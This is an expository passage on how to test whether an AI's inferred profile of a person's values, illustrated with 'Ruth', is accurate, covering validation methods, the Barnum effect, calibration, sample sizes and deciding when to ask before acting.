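| Evidence about Ruth | What it adds | What it misses |
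|---|---|---|
| Her answers to the same questions some weeks later | Whether her first answers were stable | A mistaken self-image that lasts |
| Real choices with consequences | What she gives up, and for what | Her reasons, and options she never had |
| Reports from people who know her | Behaviour she may not notice | Private motives, and the informants' own bias |
| Her judgement when rested and informed | Whether she endorses the claim | The influence of how the AI put the question |

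To check the claim about appointments, the AI could offer Ruth a real choice between keeping an appointment and attending a meeting, then ask her a week later whether she was glad of her decision. Her choice might reflect pressure from her manager, and her later answer might be an excuse. If both support the claim, they are stronger evidence than two similar questionnaire answers. Some claims can't be checked this way, such as predictions about a patient who can't communicate.

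Friends can help check a profile, but they may judge it on things other than the person's values. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that imitated one of the researchers using ten years of personal messages. The researcher's friends and colleagues chatted by text with both the person and the system and tried to pick out the real person. In an earlier round with only human players, people had relied on writing style, personality and biographical facts. An AI could imitate all of these and still be wrong about what the person would give up for their health.

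### Telling one value from another

An AI can also confuse two values. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check for this, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure several characteristics of the same people by several methods and put the correlations in one table. In this invented example, 200 people rate how much they value health and achievement on a questionnaire, and an AI scores the same two values from their diaries. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

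| | Health, questionnaire | Achievement, questionnaire | Health, AI | Achievement, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Achievement, questionnaire | 0.20 | (0.80) | | |
| Health, AI | 0.50 | 0.35 | (0.95) | |
| Achievement, AI | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | (0.95) |

Under Campbell and Fiske's approach, two measures of the same value should agree clearly better than measures of different values. The health scores from the questionnaire and the AI don't meet this standard, although their correlation of 0.50 would look respectable on its own. It is only slightly higher than the 0.40 correlation between the questionnaire's health score and the AI's achievement score, and well below the 0.70 between the AI's scores for health and achievement.

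The questionnaire scores for the two values correlate at only 0.20, so the AI is probably scoring something more general, such as how organized the writer sounds. Its reliability of 0.95 shows only that it would give similar scores if it rated the same writing again.

Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle have similar motives, so they should correlate. The AI's correlations between values should therefore be compared with those from other methods, not with a fixed limit. Those methods need to differ more than a questionnaire and a diary do, since both depend on how people see themselves. Adding informants' reports would make the test stronger. Even then, the matrix tests how well the AI's method works across many people, so a good result wouldn't prove that its profile of Ruth is right.

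Yun and colleagues found errors when a model inferred values from casual chats. One participant had enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot, and the model rated his desire for power over people at 5 out of 6, while he had rated it 2. The model's answers to the three questions about valuing wealth also contradicted one another, with an internal consistency of −0.12, compared with 0.60 for the participants' own answers.

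### Why Ruth's agreement is weak evidence

Asking Ruth whether her profile is right is a weak check, because people can accept a generic description as an accurate account of themselves. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) had 39 psychology students fill in a form about their interests and ambitions, and a week later gave each of them a personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches all contained the same 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book, yet 34 students rated theirs 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics.

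Two of the statements nearly described values. Of the 39 students, 28 agreed that security was one of their major goals in life, and 37 agreed that they liked a certain amount of change and variety. At least 26 must have agreed with both, although security and the desire for novelty conflict in Schwartz's theory. Both statements could be true of the same person because neither specifies what they would give up.

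Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed many later studies with similar results. People accepted generic sketches more readily when the sketches were flattering and, in most studies, when researchers told them the sketches were written specifically for them. Dickson and Kelly don't think this makes people gullible, because many of the statements are true and readers have nothing to compare them with.

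In a 1984 study, people rated a generic sketch as more accurate than real feedback from a personality test, but also as less individual. A developer who asked users only whether a profile was accurate could therefore choose the generic one.

A participant in Yun and colleagues' study gave the top rating both to an answer meant to reflect his views and to one meant to reflect opposite views. He explained that the two answers didn't contradict each other.

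### Picking a profile from several

A better test is to show Ruth five profiles and ask which is hers. The other four should be the average profile for people like her and the profiles of three real people of similar age and background. All five should be equally flattering, use the same format, and leave out details that would identify her, such as a sister or a postponed check-up. If she guesses, she has a 1 in 5 chance of picking correctly once and a 1 in 125 chance of picking correctly three times in a row, with new alternatives each time.

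If she succeeds, the profile contains something specific to her, but some of its lines may still be wrong. She should judge it line by line, because Forer concluded that judging a profile as a whole is more misleading than judging its statements separately. The tester could tell her that a few of the lines are deliberately false. If she accepts those too, her agreement with the rest is weak evidence that they are right.

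A corrected profile needs a new test on choices that neither the AI nor the tester has already used. People can prefer a corrected profile even when it predicts no better than the original, as in Wojtowicz and colleagues' film study.

### How people react to inferences about them

Ruth may also reject a line that is true. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. The users rated 215 inferences. They had chosen about half of these themselves, and the system had chosen the rest as especially sensitive. Participants were mostly curious and judged 77% of the inferences accurate. Forer's objection applies to the 77% figure because the study didn't test whether the same inferences would have suited other participants equally well.

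The participants' objections are more informative. In one case, the model treated a detail in a job description as a fact about the person who pasted it into the chat. In another, it inferred a regular habit from a single request. But participants were also uncomfortable with 15 inferences that they considered accurate, including some about gender identity and unpublished research. So if Ruth deletes a line from her profile, the AI shouldn't conclude that the line was false. She needs separate ways to mark it as wrong, true but private, or out of date.

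An AI needs permission to act on a profile, even an accurate one. On a five-point scale, participants' average comfort was 3.75 with ChatGPT using an inference to improve conversations, but only 2.34 with outside tools using it to act for them. Some wanted to approve each action. Ruth might be happy for an AI to know that she minds missing check-ups, but not want it to turn down a meeting for her.

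### Confidence, and people who are unusual

A well-calibrated AI is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. But an AI can be well calibrated on average while its confidence is badly wrong for some people. Suppose an AI makes the same number of predictions about each of 100 people, and is right 85% of the time for 90 of them and 35% of the time for the 10 most unusual. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so if it were 80% confident in every prediction, it would look perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence would be far too high for those ten.

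*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) helps explain such errors. Suchecki and Florès gave two language models the characteristics of 14,000 real Europeans, including their personal values, and had the models answer 15 attitude questions as each person. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone with those characteristics, but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers.

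Part of this was unavoidable, because even the typical answers correlated at only 0.44 with people's own. But the models also relied too heavily on the characteristics they were given, which accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in the models' answers, compared with about a third in people's. A model told that Ruth values security is therefore likely to attribute to her too many of the opinions that usually go with it.

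Running the model again is a poor way to measure its uncertainty. Repeated runs varied only 12% as much as real people did after accounting for their characteristics. More material can also make overconfidence worse. Li, Mo and colleagues found that longer interviews made a model more confident in its wrong predictions about new situations involving healthcare and surveillance.

A profile is most useful where Ruth differs from other people, so the tester should score those choices separately. Suppose she departs from the usual choice in 10 of 40 cases. The AI predicts a departure in eight cases and is right about five of them. Overall, it predicts 32 of the 40 choices correctly, or 80%, compared with 75% for always predicting the usual choice. But it misses half of her unusual choices and wrongly predicts three others.

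If the AI can answer "unknown", the tester has to report how many questions it answered as well as how many it got right. An AI that answers only the easiest 20 of 40 questions might get 90% of them right, but always guessing the most common answer might get 85% on the same 20.

### Change over time

A profile that passes a check in March may be wrong by December. The AI could record its predictions at the start of each month and compare them with what Ruth does. If its accuracy drops for several months, it should ask her about the relevant claims again. Some participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted inferences from a single task to expire when the task ended, which would also prevent some errors from outdated inferences.

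Models may underpredict changes of opinion. Li, Mo and colleagues found that, on healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a new situation would change someone's opinion only 49% of the time. People's own answers, given two weeks apart, agreed on this 80% of the time. But GPT-4o predicted the direction of change correctly 89% of the time.

The AI's own actions can also hide a change in a person's values. If it always keeps Ruth's medical appointments and declines the meetings that clash with them, her calendar will appear to confirm that she puts health first, even if she no longer does. Only the conflicts it leaves her to resolve are evidence of her priorities.

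### How many choices one person can supply

If an AI predicts a share p of n choices correctly, the margin of error for its accuracy is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the AI correctly predicts 75% of 40 choices, the margin of error is about 13 points, so its long-run accuracy for Ruth could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 88%. With 400 choices, the margin is about 4 points. If only 10 of the choices concern health, the margin for those is about 27 points. We also learn less from 40 choices made in one tiring month than from 40 spread over a year, because the same temporary causes may affect all the choices made that month.

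In Wellyanto and colleagues' imitation game, friends picked the real person over the AI in 13 of 20 rounds, or 65%. With so few rounds, the margin of error is about 21 points, so the result is compatible both with guessing and with recognizing the person most of the time.

Comparing the AI with a baseline on the same choices is more efficient, because only the choices where one is right and the other is wrong matter. Suppose the AI gets 30 of Ruth's 40 choices right, and a baseline that predicts the average person's answer gets 26. The AI alone is right on seven and the baseline alone on three. If they were equally good, the AI would still do at least this well on those ten choices about one time in six.

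Results from other people can improve the estimate of the AI's accuracy for Ruth. Suppose the AI's method is right 70% of the time on average, and its accuracy for different people has a standard deviation of 7 points. Its score on 40 of Ruth's choices has a standard error of about the same size. If it gets 80% of them right, the best estimate of its accuracy for her is about halfway between 70% and 80%, at 75%. This assumes that Ruth is like the people in the earlier tests, so the estimate is least reliable if she is unusual.

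### What prediction cannot settle, and how the stakes matter

Even if the AI predicts all of Ruth's choices correctly, they may not be the choices she wanted to make. A tester who scores the AI against any record, treating it as the expression of her values, is making a normative assumption. The tester should write that assumption beside the claim so that Ruth can dispute it.

How sure the AI needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. If it can ask Ruth, it should act without asking only when:

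(1 − chance of being right) × harm of a mistake < cost of asking

If wrongly playing another episode is four times as bad for Ruth as answering a question, the AI needs to be more than 75% sure before it plays one without asking. If wrongly moving her check-up is 50 times as bad, it needs to be more than 98% sure. To show at the usual 95% level of confidence that it is wrong less than 2% of the time, it would need about 150 correct predictions in a row. Ruth is unlikely to have 150 conflicts between check-ups and meetings, so the AI should ask her each time.

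Correct predictions about television or meetings, however many, would not justify leaving a decision about a ventilator to the AI. The stakes are far higher, and the person may be unable to answer questions by the time that decision has to be made.
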